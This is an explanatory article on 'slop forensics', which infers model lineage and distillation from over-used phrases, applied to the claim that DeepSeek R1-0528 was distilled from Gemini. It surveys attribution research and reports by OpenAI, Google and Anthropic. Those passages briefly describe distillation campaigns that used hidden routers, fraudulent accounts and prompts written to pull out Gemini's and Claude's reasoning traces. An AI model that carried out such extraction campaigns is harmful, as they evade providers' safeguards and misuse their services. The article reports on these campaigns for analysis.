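# Slop forensics: inferring language model lineage and distillation from over-used phrases

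## How a slop profile and a lineage tree are made

Slop forensics is a method of comparing language models by the words and phrases they over-use. Sam Paech, an independent researcher, released it in 2025 as an open-source toolkit. The toolkit lists each model's over-used words, bigrams and trigrams (runs of two and three consecutive words). It then arranges the models in a lineage tree, a branching diagram that places models with similar lists close together. Such a tree is interesting mainly because it might reveal that one company trained its model on text from another company's model.

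In one form of distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on outputs collected from another, the teacher. The student learns to write like the teacher, so it probably also picks up the teacher's over-used phrases. If it does, anyone who can prompt both models can look for the overlap without seeing the training data or either model's weights.

In everyday use, "slop" means low-quality AI text in general. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, found no agreed definition of the term and built a taxonomy from interviews with experts in language processing, writing and philosophy. Paech uses the term much more narrowly, for words and phrases that language models use far more often than human writers do. This definition has the advantage that a program can count the slop in a text. A model's slop profile lists the words and phrases that it overuses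 most.

Before working on slop forensics, Paech (2023) introduced *EQ-Bench*, a benchmark of emotional intelligence in which a model predicts how intensely the characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. The EQ-Bench website also has a creative-writing leaderboard with a "slop" score for each model. Clicking the "i" beside that score opens the model's slop profile, as Breunig (2025) explains in *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry*. Breunig was writing about a lineage tree that Paech had used to suggest that the Chinese company DeepSeek had changed teachers for its model R1-0528.

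### From stories to a profile

Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* consists of four Python scripts, published under the MIT licence. The first, `generate_dataset.py`, sends the same prompts to every model and saves the replies in one file per model. If one model wrote about dragons and another about tax law, their vocabulary would differ because of the subject rather than habit. By default the prompts ask for creative writing, which leaves a model free to choose details such as names and gestures, and its habits show up in those choices. The sample command in Paech's instructions requests about 100 outputs per model.

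The second script, `slop_profile.py`, discards numbers and stop-words (very common words such as "the" and "and"), then counts the remaining words, bigrams and trigrams. The phrase "voice barely above a whisper" therefore appears in a profile as "voice barely whisper". The script writes a detailed file for each model and a combined file for all of them. These files contain the phrases and scores for repetition, vocabulary complexity and overall use of known slop.

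A raw count would mostly turn up phrases that are common in all storytelling, so the method needs a human baseline. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, define the over-representation ratio of a pattern p as

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

where f_LLM(p) is the frequency of the pattern in the model's outputs and f_human(p) its frequency in human writing. For single words the human frequencies come from wordfreq, a Python library. For bigrams and trigrams Paech and colleagues counted phrases in a collection of Reddit fiction and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model that they studied closely. These are some of the results for gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google:

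| Pattern | Type | Times the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| elara | single word | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | single word | 3,833 |
| shimmered | single word | 2,882 |
| stammered | single word | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | trigram | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | trigram | 731 |
| said voice devoid | trigram | 693 |
| felt profound sense | trigram | 550 |

The largest of these ratios are unstable because their denominators are tiny. Human writers hardly ever use the name "Elara", for example. If a model uses two trigrams equally often, and the human collection contains one of them once and the other twice, the first gets double the ratio of the second because of a single sentence in Project Gutenberg. For a phrase that never appears in the human collection, the ratio is undefined. When Paech and colleagues compiled a list of trigrams for gemma-3-12b to avoid, they handled such phrases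 separately and gave them 200 of the 500 places.

The habits are still visible in raw counts. In one Mistral model's replies to 96 writing prompts, Paech and colleagues found the trigram "eyes never leaving" 102 times and "voice barely whisper" 62 times.

The third script, `create_slop_lists.py`, pools the models' data to produce general lists of over-used words, bigrams and trigrams, plus a list of longer phrases copied exactly from the outputs. These lists are useful to people who want to recognise or remove slop, but they are not used to draw the tree. The fourth script, `generate_phylo_trees.py`, draws the tree from the combined file of profiles.

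### Two recipes for the tree

The toolkit and the *Antislop* paper build their trees differently, and a result from one need not hold in the other.

Paech borrows the toolkit's method from biology. The script takes each model's top words, bigrams and trigrams, up to a set maximum, and turns each model into a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every phrase on its list and a 0 for the rest. It passes the rows to PHYLIP, a package of programs that biologists use to infer evolutionary trees. PHYLIP treats each model as a species and each phrase as a trait that the species has or lacks. Its program `pars` then searches for the tree that explains the rows with the fewest gains and losses of phrases along its branches, a criterion biologists call parsimony. If PHYLIP is missing or fails, the script falls back on hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar models first and keeps joining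 the resulting groups until one tree remains. The script outputs the tree in two standard file formats, along with a set of pictures that each highlight a different model.

In *Antislop*, Paech and colleagues group models by hierarchical clustering. For each model, they list the 120 words, 40 bigrams and 40 trigrams that are most over-represented in its output. A phrase qualifies only if it appears in responses to at least three separate prompts, which excludes a character's name repeated forty times in a single story. They then compare every pair of models by the average distance between the ranks of the items on their two lists, and cluster the models using those distances.

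Ranks show how high a phrase stands on each model's list, while ones and zeros show only whether it is there. If a phrase is third on one model's list and ninetieth on another's, the toolkit records a match, while the rank method records a gap of 87 places. The toolkit can also exaggerate small differences at the cut-off. If a phrase takes the last place on one model's list and falls one place short of the other's, the toolkit counts it as present for one and absent for the other, although the two models may use it at almost the same rate. The rank method, however, must assign some rank to a phrase that is missing from one of the two lists, and the appendix to *Antislop* does not specify which. That choice could affect the distances a good deal when the lists overlap only partly.

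### Counting changes in a small case

An invented example with four models and six phrases shows how parsimony works on the table. Model A is a student whose teacher we want to identify. B and C come from two vendors that might have supplied A's training text, and D is unrelated to the others.

| | Phrase 1 | Phrase 2 | Phrase 3 | Phrase 4 | Phrase 5 | Phrase 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
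| Student A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Vendor model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Vendor model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Unrelated model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Changes if A pairs with B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Changes if A pairs with C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Changes if A pairs with D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Four models can form only three branching patterns, depending on which model is paired with A; the other two form the second pair. Phrase 1 is on the lists of A and B only. This requires one change, on the branch between the two pairs, if A and B are paired, and two changes otherwise. Phrase 3 is on the lists of A and C, so it supports pairing those two. Phrase 4 is on every list and requires no changes on any tree, while phrase 5, which only A has, requires one change on any tree. Adding up the rows gives totals of 6, 8 and 9 changes for the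 three trees, and the program chooses the tree with the fewest, which pairs A with B.

Now the developer releases a new version of A, whose row is 001111. It has lost phrases 1 and 2 and gained phrase 6. The totals become 6 if A is paired with B, 5 with C and 6 with D, so A moves across the tree to pair with C. In a drawing of the tree, this looks like a clear change of teacher.

This result depends on phrase 3 alone. Phrases 1 and 2 are now only on B's list, and phrase 6 is now missing only from B's, so each of them requires one change on every tree. Without phrase 3, all three trees need 4 changes, and phrase 3 was already on A's list before the update. The phrases that the new version lost are evidence that it has moved away from B, but C and D both lack those phrases and both have the one it gained, so the changes don't link it to C in particular.

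Hierarchical clustering on the same table would not answer the question any better. A method that joins the closest pair first would start with a tie, because the new A and C differ in only one phrase, as do C and D.

Real profiles contain many more phrases, and dozens of them may support moving a model to a different place in the tree. But the drawn tree doesn't show whether a placement requires one fewer change than the alternative or fifty fewer, so readers have to compare the totals to judge how firm it is.

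### How PHYLIP searches, and what a consensus adds

A person can check every tree for four models by hand. Ten models allow 2,027,025 branching patterns, and the number rises steeply with each added model, so PHYLIP tries only some of them. According to the University of Washington's main PHYLIP manual, the program starts with the first few species (here, models) in the input file. It adds the others one at a time, trying each at every possible position and keeping the best result. After each addition, it swaps neighbouring parts of the tree to see whether any swap reduces the number of changes. Once all the species are in place, it also removes each subtree in turn and tries it everywhere else.

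The search usually finds a good tree, but it can stop at one that no single rearrangement improves, even though a better tree exists. The result can also depend on the order of the species in the file. The manual therefore recommends running the search many times with the species in random order, an option that is off by default in `pars`.

The program can also find several equally good trees. According to its documentation, *PARS* (Felsenstein, 2004), it saves up to 100 tied trees unless the user changes the limit, and it keeps a branch if even one trait could have changed along it. A fork in a tree of models may therefore depend on a single phrase, as it did in the invented example.

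The optional last step uses another PHYLIP program, `consense`, which reads a file of trees and builds a single tree from the groups that occur most often among them (Felsenstein, 2004, *CONSENSE*). A strict consensus keeps only the groups found in every tree, while a majority-rule consensus keeps those found in more than half. The value of this step depends on how the input trees were made. Biologists commonly resample their traits at random many times with a companion program, `seqboot`, build a tree from each sample and then take the consensus. A group that appears in 95 per cent of those trees does not depend on a few traits that happen to support it. Paech's instructions call for `pars` and `consense` but describe no resampling. A consensus of the tied trees from one table shows where those trees agree, which is much less informative than a margin of error.

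In the manual from the University of Washington, Felsenstein stresses that different methods can agree on a tree that lacks statistical support. If 51 of 100 traits favour one tree and 49 favour another, many different methods will return the first tree, even though a 51 to 49 split is not statistically distinguishable from an even one. Agreement between the toolkit's parsimony tree and its clustering tree would likewise be weak evidence that the tree is right, because both start from the same phrases.

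Parsimony also comes with assumptions that suit phrases rather badly. Felsenstein lists among them that different traits evolve independently, and so do different lineages. Yet "flickered", "flicker" and "flickering" are three separate entries in the profiles, and so are "voice barely whisper", "said voice barely" and "voice barely audible". A model that picks up one habit may therefore score several matches. As for independent lineages, distillation is precisely a case in which one lineage borrows from another. (Some biologists and philosophers, as Felsenstein acknowledges, dispute that parsimony makes such assumptions at all.)

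### What the shape of a tree leaves out

Words and phrases that nearly every model uses cannot help to sort models. Paech and colleagues found "flickered" on the top-word lists of 66 out of 67 models (98.5 per cent). Such a word adds exactly one change to a parsimony tree wherever the models are placed, so it has no influence on the result. "Gaze" is on 80.6 per cent of the lists. Trigrams are less universal, with "voice barely whisper" on 68.7 per cent of lists, "air thick scent" on 49.3 per cent and "long shadows across" on 19.4 per cent. The useful phrases are those that some models share and many others lack, and these may be becoming rarer. Breunig observed that models were converging on names such as "Elara" that had once been distinctive. Developers can also remove slop on purpose by training a model to avoid it.

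The prompts also influence which words appear on the lists. Among the most common entries for the 67 models are "containment", on 77.6 per cent of the lists, and "addendum", on 74.6 per cent. These read more like the vocabulary of a mock official report than like narrative tics, most likely because a few of the prompts called for that kind of story. If at least three prompts did, the three-prompt rule would not remove these words. Paech and colleagues note that the method is domain-specific, and that professional writing would yield different over-used patterns from fiction. A tree built from stories is therefore a poor guide to where a model learned mathematics or programming.

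Closeness on a tree also doesn't show the direction of copying. Every model, teacher or student, sits at the tip of a branch, and the forks represent hypothetical ancestors. If A and B share a fork, A may have learned from B, B from A, or both from a third source. A root would at least put the forks in order of time, but `pars` produces an unrooted tree and by default draws whichever model comes first in the file as the outlier.

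Other methods that build trees from model outputs also have difficulty placing the root. *PhyloLM* (2024) reports a test on a family of models whose true descent was known. The method rebuilt the family tree very closely from the outputs of the five latest models, but put the root in the wrong place. *LLM DNA* (2025) joins models by the distance between numerical summaries of their behaviour and puts the root at the midpoint of the tree. The resulting tree generally matched the order of releases, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3. But midpoint rooting is reliable only if all branches change at about the same speed, and the same tree suggests that the Qwen and Gemma families changed faster than Llama. Release dates are a simpler guide for slop profiles, because a model cannot have learned from one that did not yet exist.

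A branching tree works worst for a student with several teachers, because it gives each model only one place. Developers can mix outputs from any number of models. Suppose that the original A in the example learned phrases 1 and 2 from B and phrase 3 from C. The best tree still puts A beside B. It treats phrase 3 as two unconnected changes, so it doesn't show C's contribution.

The choice of models matters just as much, because a tree has to attach every model somewhere, even if that model's real teacher is not in the tree. Without C in the example, the new version of A is closest to D, even though the two have no connection. It differs from D in two phrases and from B in five.

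## DeepSeek R1-0528 and the claim of a switch to Gemini

DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025, according to NVIDIA's model card (2025). It was an update to R1, the model that had made the Chinese company famous in January. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. On 29 May Paech posted a lineage tree in which the original R1 was near OpenAI's models and R1-0528 was near Google's Gemini family. He suggested that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini to write its synthetic training data.

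Breunig, who wrote about the tree the next day, also called the switch only "likely". He reproduced pictures of R1-0528's slop profile and the tree. Paech published these without an error estimate or a test of the method on models with known teachers, so readers could not tell how often such a move in the tree might have another cause.

DeepSeek's own distilled models could be used to test whether a tree places a student near its teacher. Alongside R1-0528, DeepSeek released a small model made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on R1-0528's chains of thought, as the Chinese model-sharing site ModelScope reported. The January release had come with six more distilled models, four built on Qwen 2.5 and two on Llama 3, according to Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*. If a tree placed these students beside R1, a move like R1-0528's would be better evidence of a new teacher. If it left them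 beside Qwen and Llama, that would show that a student can learn a good deal from a teacher without moving. Either result would need to be interpreted carefully, because the Qwen3 student learned from chains of thought, while Paech builds his trees mostly from stories.

### What users noticed

Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter post *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (2025) collected reactions to the release. A user called xjdr found that the model had a "distinctly gemini 2.5 pro 0325 flavor", referring to the Gemini version of 25 March 2025. Another, Gallabytes, thought the distillation claims were probably true because the output had shifted from resembling that of OpenAI's GPT-4o to resembling Gemini's. But a third user, Cabinet, thought that much of the new model's output resembled GPT-4o's, and noticed this more on DeepSeek's website than through its API. None of them describes a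 blind comparison, and some may have had Paech's tree in mind, so these impressions add little independent support.

The commentator Teortaxes described R1-0528's chains of thought as "totally different in manner" from the old R1's, and considered the distillation claim sound because Gemini's reasoning traces had been visible to users. OpenAI had hidden the chain of thought of its o1 model, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*, though she added that o1's step-by-step answers might be enough to train a rival. A developer who wanted complete worked reasoning therefore had a reason to prefer Gemini. But copying reasoning about mathematics would not obviously change the phrases in a short story. If Gemini was the teacher, either the training text also included ordinary prose, or the manner of the traces carried over into the finished answers.

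### The same base with new post-training

A change between two versions of a student model is more informative than one version's resemblance to another model, which could come from anything that went into the student. The change can only come from something that differed between the two versions.

Developers make a model like R1 in two stages. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, and post-training then uses examples and rewards to train it to answer questions. For R1-0528, DeepSeek repeated only the second stage. It again started from V3 Base, released in December 2024, and used more computing power for post-training, according to the company's announcement as reported in Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025). ModelScope also reported that the base was the same and that only the post-training methods had changed.

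The article *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* describes an upgrade from 671 to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The increase probably reflects a difference in counting rather than a different base model. ModelScope's figure of 685 billion includes 14 billion in an extra module for predicting several tokens at once, and NVIDIA gives 671 billion for R1-0528 itself.

So both versions had the same pre-training text, which can't explain why the second one writes differently. The base model also dates from December 2024, so it cannot have learned from the output of a Gemini version that appeared in March 2025.

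The comparison still can't isolate the effect of a switch to Gemini, because DeepSeek changed several things in post-training at once. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* notes that DeepSeek did not disclose its fine-tuning data or methods, but DeepSeek did claim that the new version was better at writing and editing long prose. The new version also reasons for longer, using an average of 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question on the AIME mathematics test, up from 12,000. Planning a story at greater length may well change the words a model chooses, even without a new teacher model.

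Between the two R1 releases, DeepSeek also updated V3. The update, V3-0324, is dated 24 March, one day before the Gemini version that xjdr had in mind. If V3-0324 already had much the same slop profile as R1-0528, that Gemini version could not be the original source of the profile, although an older Gemini model could.

The comparison provides much less evidence about the first half of Paech's claim, that DeepSeek had previously used OpenAI's outputs. The original R1 has no earlier version to compare it with, so its resemblance to OpenAI's models could come from pre-training.

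### What else could produce the shift

AI-written text on the open web is a good explanation for that earlier resemblance. ChatGPT had been popular for two years by the end of 2024, so any large collection of web pages from then would contain a lot of its prose. But it doesn't explain a shift towards Gemini within four months. The pre-training text stayed the same, and any AI-written web text DeepSeek added in post-training would come from several vendors' models, with no obvious reason for Gemini's to suddenly dominate.

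Gemini's phrases could also have reached DeepSeek without DeepSeek ever prompting Gemini. Breunig warns that models are likely to converge when developers share datasets or use the same models to generate new data. DeepSeek might have trained on a large public set of Gemini's answers, or generated its training examples with another model that was trained on Gemini's outputs. This explanation predicts a quick shift towards one vendor, and the resulting slop profile might look just like one from direct use. If the source was a public dataset, though, other developers' models trained on it should also have moved towards Gemini, and a tree with enough models from the same months could show whether they did.

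Similar preference training is harder to assess. In preference training, people or other models rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Two companies that reward the same qualities may end up with similar prose even if neither uses the other's text. This could happen within four months, but it would lead to a style that many vendors share and wouldn't particularly explain why R1-0528 ended up close to Gemini. Cabinet's complaint that R1-0528 had become more "productized" and sycophantic fits this explanation fairly well.

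Preference training does point to one vendor when Gemini itself rates the answers. If Gemini gives higher ratings to prose like its own, a student trained on those ratings will drift towards Gemini's style, even if Gemini wrote none of the text in the training data. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek did this with Anthropic's model Claude, which graded answers against rubrics to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

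Deliberate training on Gemini's outputs would most directly produce the shift, and four months is plenty of time. Distillers can change teacher models quickly. Anthropic observed a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek also had good reasons to use someone else's model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on the podcast *Latent Space* that Chinese labs "obviously should do this", according to the podcast site StationLM. He said that they are very short of chips and that using an API is much easier than generating synthetic data themselves. These reasons make distillation more likely in general, but they apply to any good model with an API. Lambert also said that the strongest model is not necessarily the best teacher, so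 Gemini's quality alone would not make it the obvious choice. One user quoted by Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's attempts to curb distillation had worked, which would give DeepSeek a reason to use another company's model.

Web text is therefore a poor explanation for the change, and ordinary preference training is not much better. The explanations that fit well all involve Gemini in R1-0528's post-training, whether DeepSeek used it directly, used it as a judge or received its text from someone else. This assumes that R1-0528 gained phrases typical of Gemini, rather than moving mainly by losing others, as model A did in the invented example. Phrase counts can't easily separate these possibilities, but a provider's records might, because they show who sent the prompts.

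### What the providers reported

Shortly after the original R1 came out, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says both companies claimed that DeepSeek had trained the original R1 partly on ChatGPT. If the claim is right, it supports the first half of Paech's inference but has no bearing on Gemini. Nolan cautioned at the time that OpenAI might struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without access to internal company data.

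OpenAI went further in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models automatically. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI described this as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its work and that of other US labs, and said that DeepSeek was using the results to train the next generation of R1.

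According to FDD's summary of the memo, DeepSeek had continued to take from ChatGPT over the past year, which does not fit easily with a clean switch from OpenAI to Gemini. DeepSeek may have used both vendors at once, which a tree would not show, or gone back to OpenAI after R1-0528.

Google's records could provide the best test of the second half of Paech's claim. On the same day as OpenAI's memo, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes attempts to copy Gemini. In one campaign of over 100,000 prompts, the attackers told Gemini to keep its thinking in the same language as the user's input. Google believes they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English across a wide range of tasks. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the internal reasoning traces. The report confirms that people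 were trying to distil Gemini, but it attributes the attempts only to researchers and private companies around the world and does not name DeepSeek or any student model.

Anthropic's report of 23 February 2026 names DeepSeek, but the alleged teacher is Claude, not Gemini. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was over 150,000 exchanges, about 1 per cent of the total. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce chains of thought to train on.

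These records identify the people collecting the outputs much better than a list of phrases can. They are weaker evidence that a model was trained on those outputs, since a company can collect them and never use them. The report doesn't identify which DeepSeek model, if any, was trained on Claude's outputs. Anthropic got closer to identifying a specific model in MiniMax's case, because it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and it checked the timing against the company's public product plans.

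*US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models. In December 2026 the news site The Information reported, in *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, that Chinese developers were rushing to distil Google's latest models after Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. Paech had inferred this kind of switch a year and a half earlier, so the report makes his explanation more plausible, but it concerns much newer versions of Gemini.

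None of these accounts links Gemini to R1-0528. The FDD brief mentions the idea that DeepSeek used Gemini for its updated R1, but attributes it only to "some AI developers". Those developers may well include Paech, so the brief should not count as separate confirmation.

### DeepSeek's side

Mowshowitz notes that DeepSeek explicitly denied having distilled other companies' models for the original R1, though he considered the denial questionable after R1-0528. DeepSeek published a paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company said that the model had learned its reasoning strategies, such as checking its own work, through reinforcement learning and without following tactics prescribed by humans. Both the denial and the paper concern the January model, so neither addresses a claim about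 what DeepSeek added to R1-0528 in the following months.

DeepSeek had not responded publicly to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed reported on them in February 2026. After the American agencies' statement in September, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry also described distillation as a common and neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones.

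## Whether word habits identify a model and its teacher

Paech's inference about R1-0528 assumes that a model's word habits are distinctive enough to identify it, and that training on a teacher's outputs passes enough of those habits on to the student. Researchers have tested both assumptions on models whose identity or training they knew, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

### Telling models apart

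In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of five models had written a text. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all answered the same general prompts. The classifier learned from 10,000 answers per model and then labelled 1,000 new ones from each. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

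To find out what the classifier was using, Sun and colleagues altered the texts and retrained it on each altered version. They also tried a much simpler classifier that uses only word and bigram frequencies.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy (chance 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
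| Word and bigram frequencies only | 85.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone preserves most of the signal, which supports a method based on counting words. But the signal does not depend entirely on exact words, since the classifier still did well after another model had paraphrased or translated the text and replaced much of the wording. This is presumably because models' outputs also differ in what they mention and how much detail they give.

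The 97.1 per cent figure comes from a classifier that had thousands of labelled examples from every candidate and could use anything that separated these five models, so it does not estimate how well slop forensics works. Some of the most useful phrases were quite ordinary, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. A slop profile would miss some of these because human writers use them often too. The lineage tree, unlike the classifier, is built without labelled examples.

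Sun and colleagues could tell the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its post-trained version 96.8 per cent of the time. Evidently, post-training can change a model's writing a great deal even when the pre-training is the same. This is relevant to R1-0528, which shares its base model with the original R1.

### What differs when the training data are the same

Two models may write differently because they learned from different text or because some other part of their training differed. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, separated these causes by training models from scratch. They first tested six public models of about 7 billion parameters, which had different training data, and their classifier identified which model had written a text 85.0 per cent of the time (chance was 16.7 per cent). Then they trained sets of three models on the same 100 billion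 tokens of web text, varying one other part of training at a time.

| What differed between the three models | Accuracy (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters (0.5, 1 or 3 billion) | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (the size of each training update) | 49.4% |
| Random seed | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 43.0% |

Identical data therefore removed most, but not all, of the difference between models. The random seed sets both a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and the order had the larger effect on word frequencies. When Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens, the differences due to the seed shrank.

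They found the same thing on a smaller scale in fine-tuning. Three copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same instructions in different orders, could be told apart 40.3 per cent of the time. So if DeepSeek had only repeated its post-training on the old data, R1's word counts would probably have changed a little. A change that small could hardly move R1 from OpenAI's part of a tree to Gemini's, unless the placement depended on only a few phrases.

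### What a shared teacher does, and what DeepSeek resembled

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a teacher's habits pass to its students. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where chance is 50. They then fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. The classifier told these two students apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

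These two experiments are good evidence that a student's style follows its training text. The conditions were favourable, though, because the students' post-training consisted entirely of the teacher's text. Neither experiment required the classifier to name a teacher. The first also confirms that two models can resemble each other only because they had the same teacher.

To roughly measure how similar the models were, Sun and colleagues added a sixth, Microsoft's Phi-4, which was trained on a lot of synthetic data. They left out each model in turn, trained a classifier on the other five, and recorded which of the five it chose for the missing model's answers. The classifiers labelled 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, and tended to choose ChatGPT for Claude and Gemini too. They labelled 76.0 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and 55.9 per cent of ChatGPT's as Phi-4's.

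The ChatGPT result shows that a model's nearest match may not be its teacher. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from August 2024 and the Phi-4 report from December, so GPT-4o cannot have learned from Phi-4. DeepSeek-V3 also came out in December 2024, so a common source, possibly text from OpenAI's models, would explain its resemblance to Phi-4 better than one having trained on the other's output. Like a lineage tree, the classifier also had to place every answer somewhere, even when the match was poor.

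The tests on pairs of models are more informative about which models DeepSeek resembled before R1-0528. Of all ten pairs, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the hardest to tell apart, at 97.2 per cent accuracy (about 56 mistakes in 2,000 test answers), and Gemini and DeepSeek were the easiest, at 99.9 per cent (about 2 mistakes). This is consistent with Paech's account, in which DeepSeek's writing started out closer to OpenAI's than to Google's, although the model tested was V3, not R1.

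Gao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs*, found instead that DeepSeek's output was most similar to Gemini's and Claude's. But they had the models classify short texts, for example as human- or AI-written, so similarity mostly meant giving the same answers. The result therefore does not really conflict with a comparison of prose.

### Naming the teacher of a GPT-2 student

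In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model's text reveals its teacher. The student was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the possible teachers were five open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. Each teacher wrote training data for seven datasets. Three were summarising tasks (news articles, film reviews and biomedical papers), three were multiple-choice questions answered with a chain of reasoning, and the last, Alpaca, consisted of general instructions. Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on one teacher's data and then tried to identify the teacher.

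Choosing the candidate teacher whose outputs were most similar to the student's worked barely better than chance. The tests used two measures of similarity: word counts and BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. The average AUC was about 0.52. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct match scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. On one of the question-answering datasets, a student of Llama 3 8B had a word-count similarity of 0.54 with its real teacher and 0.56 with Llama 3 70B.

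Comparing perplexities didn't work either. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a given model, so a student's text should have fairly low perplexity under its teacher. But some summaries by Gemma's student had much higher perplexity under Gemma.

Raw similarity probably fails partly because two summaries of the same article share its vocabulary, whoever wrote them. Slop profiles use a human baseline that filters out some of that vocabulary, so the failure is a reason for caution about slop forensics but doesn't show whether it works.

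Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with classifiers that learn which features go with which teacher. One used n-grams of up to four words, and another used BERT, an older language model. A third used part-of-speech templates, which are recurring sequences of grammatical categories. For example, "the old house by" and "a quiet corner of" both fit the template determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. This classifier tried to identify the teacher from the student's text using the 50 most common four-category templates.

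| Dataset | BERT | N-grams | Part-of-speech templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| PubMed (biomedical summaries) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (review summaries) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA (questions) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| OpenbookQA (questions) | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| QuaRel (questions) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

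Chance accuracy is 0.20. These accuracies match the paper's results for 1,000 test examples, but its text quotes somewhat lower figures that match its results for 50 examples.

Templates beat n-grams on six of the seven datasets, but by only two or three points on CNN/Daily Mail, PubMed and OpenbookQA. N-grams are one point ahead on Alpaca, the dataset most like ordinary chatbot use. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that n-gram similarity alone is unreliable. This is true of the similarity scores, but a trained n-gram classifier did at least twice as well as chance on every dataset.

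These results are still far too weak to support an accusation. Even in the best case, on PubMed, the method picks the wrong teacher 29 per cent of the time, and Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical implications "a bit unclear". The pool of candidate teachers may have made the task unusually hard, because it contains two Llama models and two from Mistral, and models from the same company are presumably harder to tell apart than models from different companies. But the pool also made the task easier in one important way, because it always included the real teacher among its five candidates.

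### From GPT-2 to a frontier model writing fiction

It is hard to say whether these accuracies are too low or too high for a case like DeepSeek's. The GPT-2 students were easy cases in that each had one teacher and no later training. Wadhwa and colleagues list multiple teachers and further fine-tuning, both likely in a company's model, among the things that could hide a teacher's traces.

The tasks were harder than fiction, though, because a summary leaves the writer few choices. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of eight models wrote a text. It was right 87.8 per cent of the time on creative writing, but only 39.4 per cent when the models combined given sources and 35.9 per cent when they rewrote a text (chance was 12.5 per cent). Stories are therefore a sensible choice for slop profiles, and a test like Wadhwa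 and colleagues' might well do better on them.

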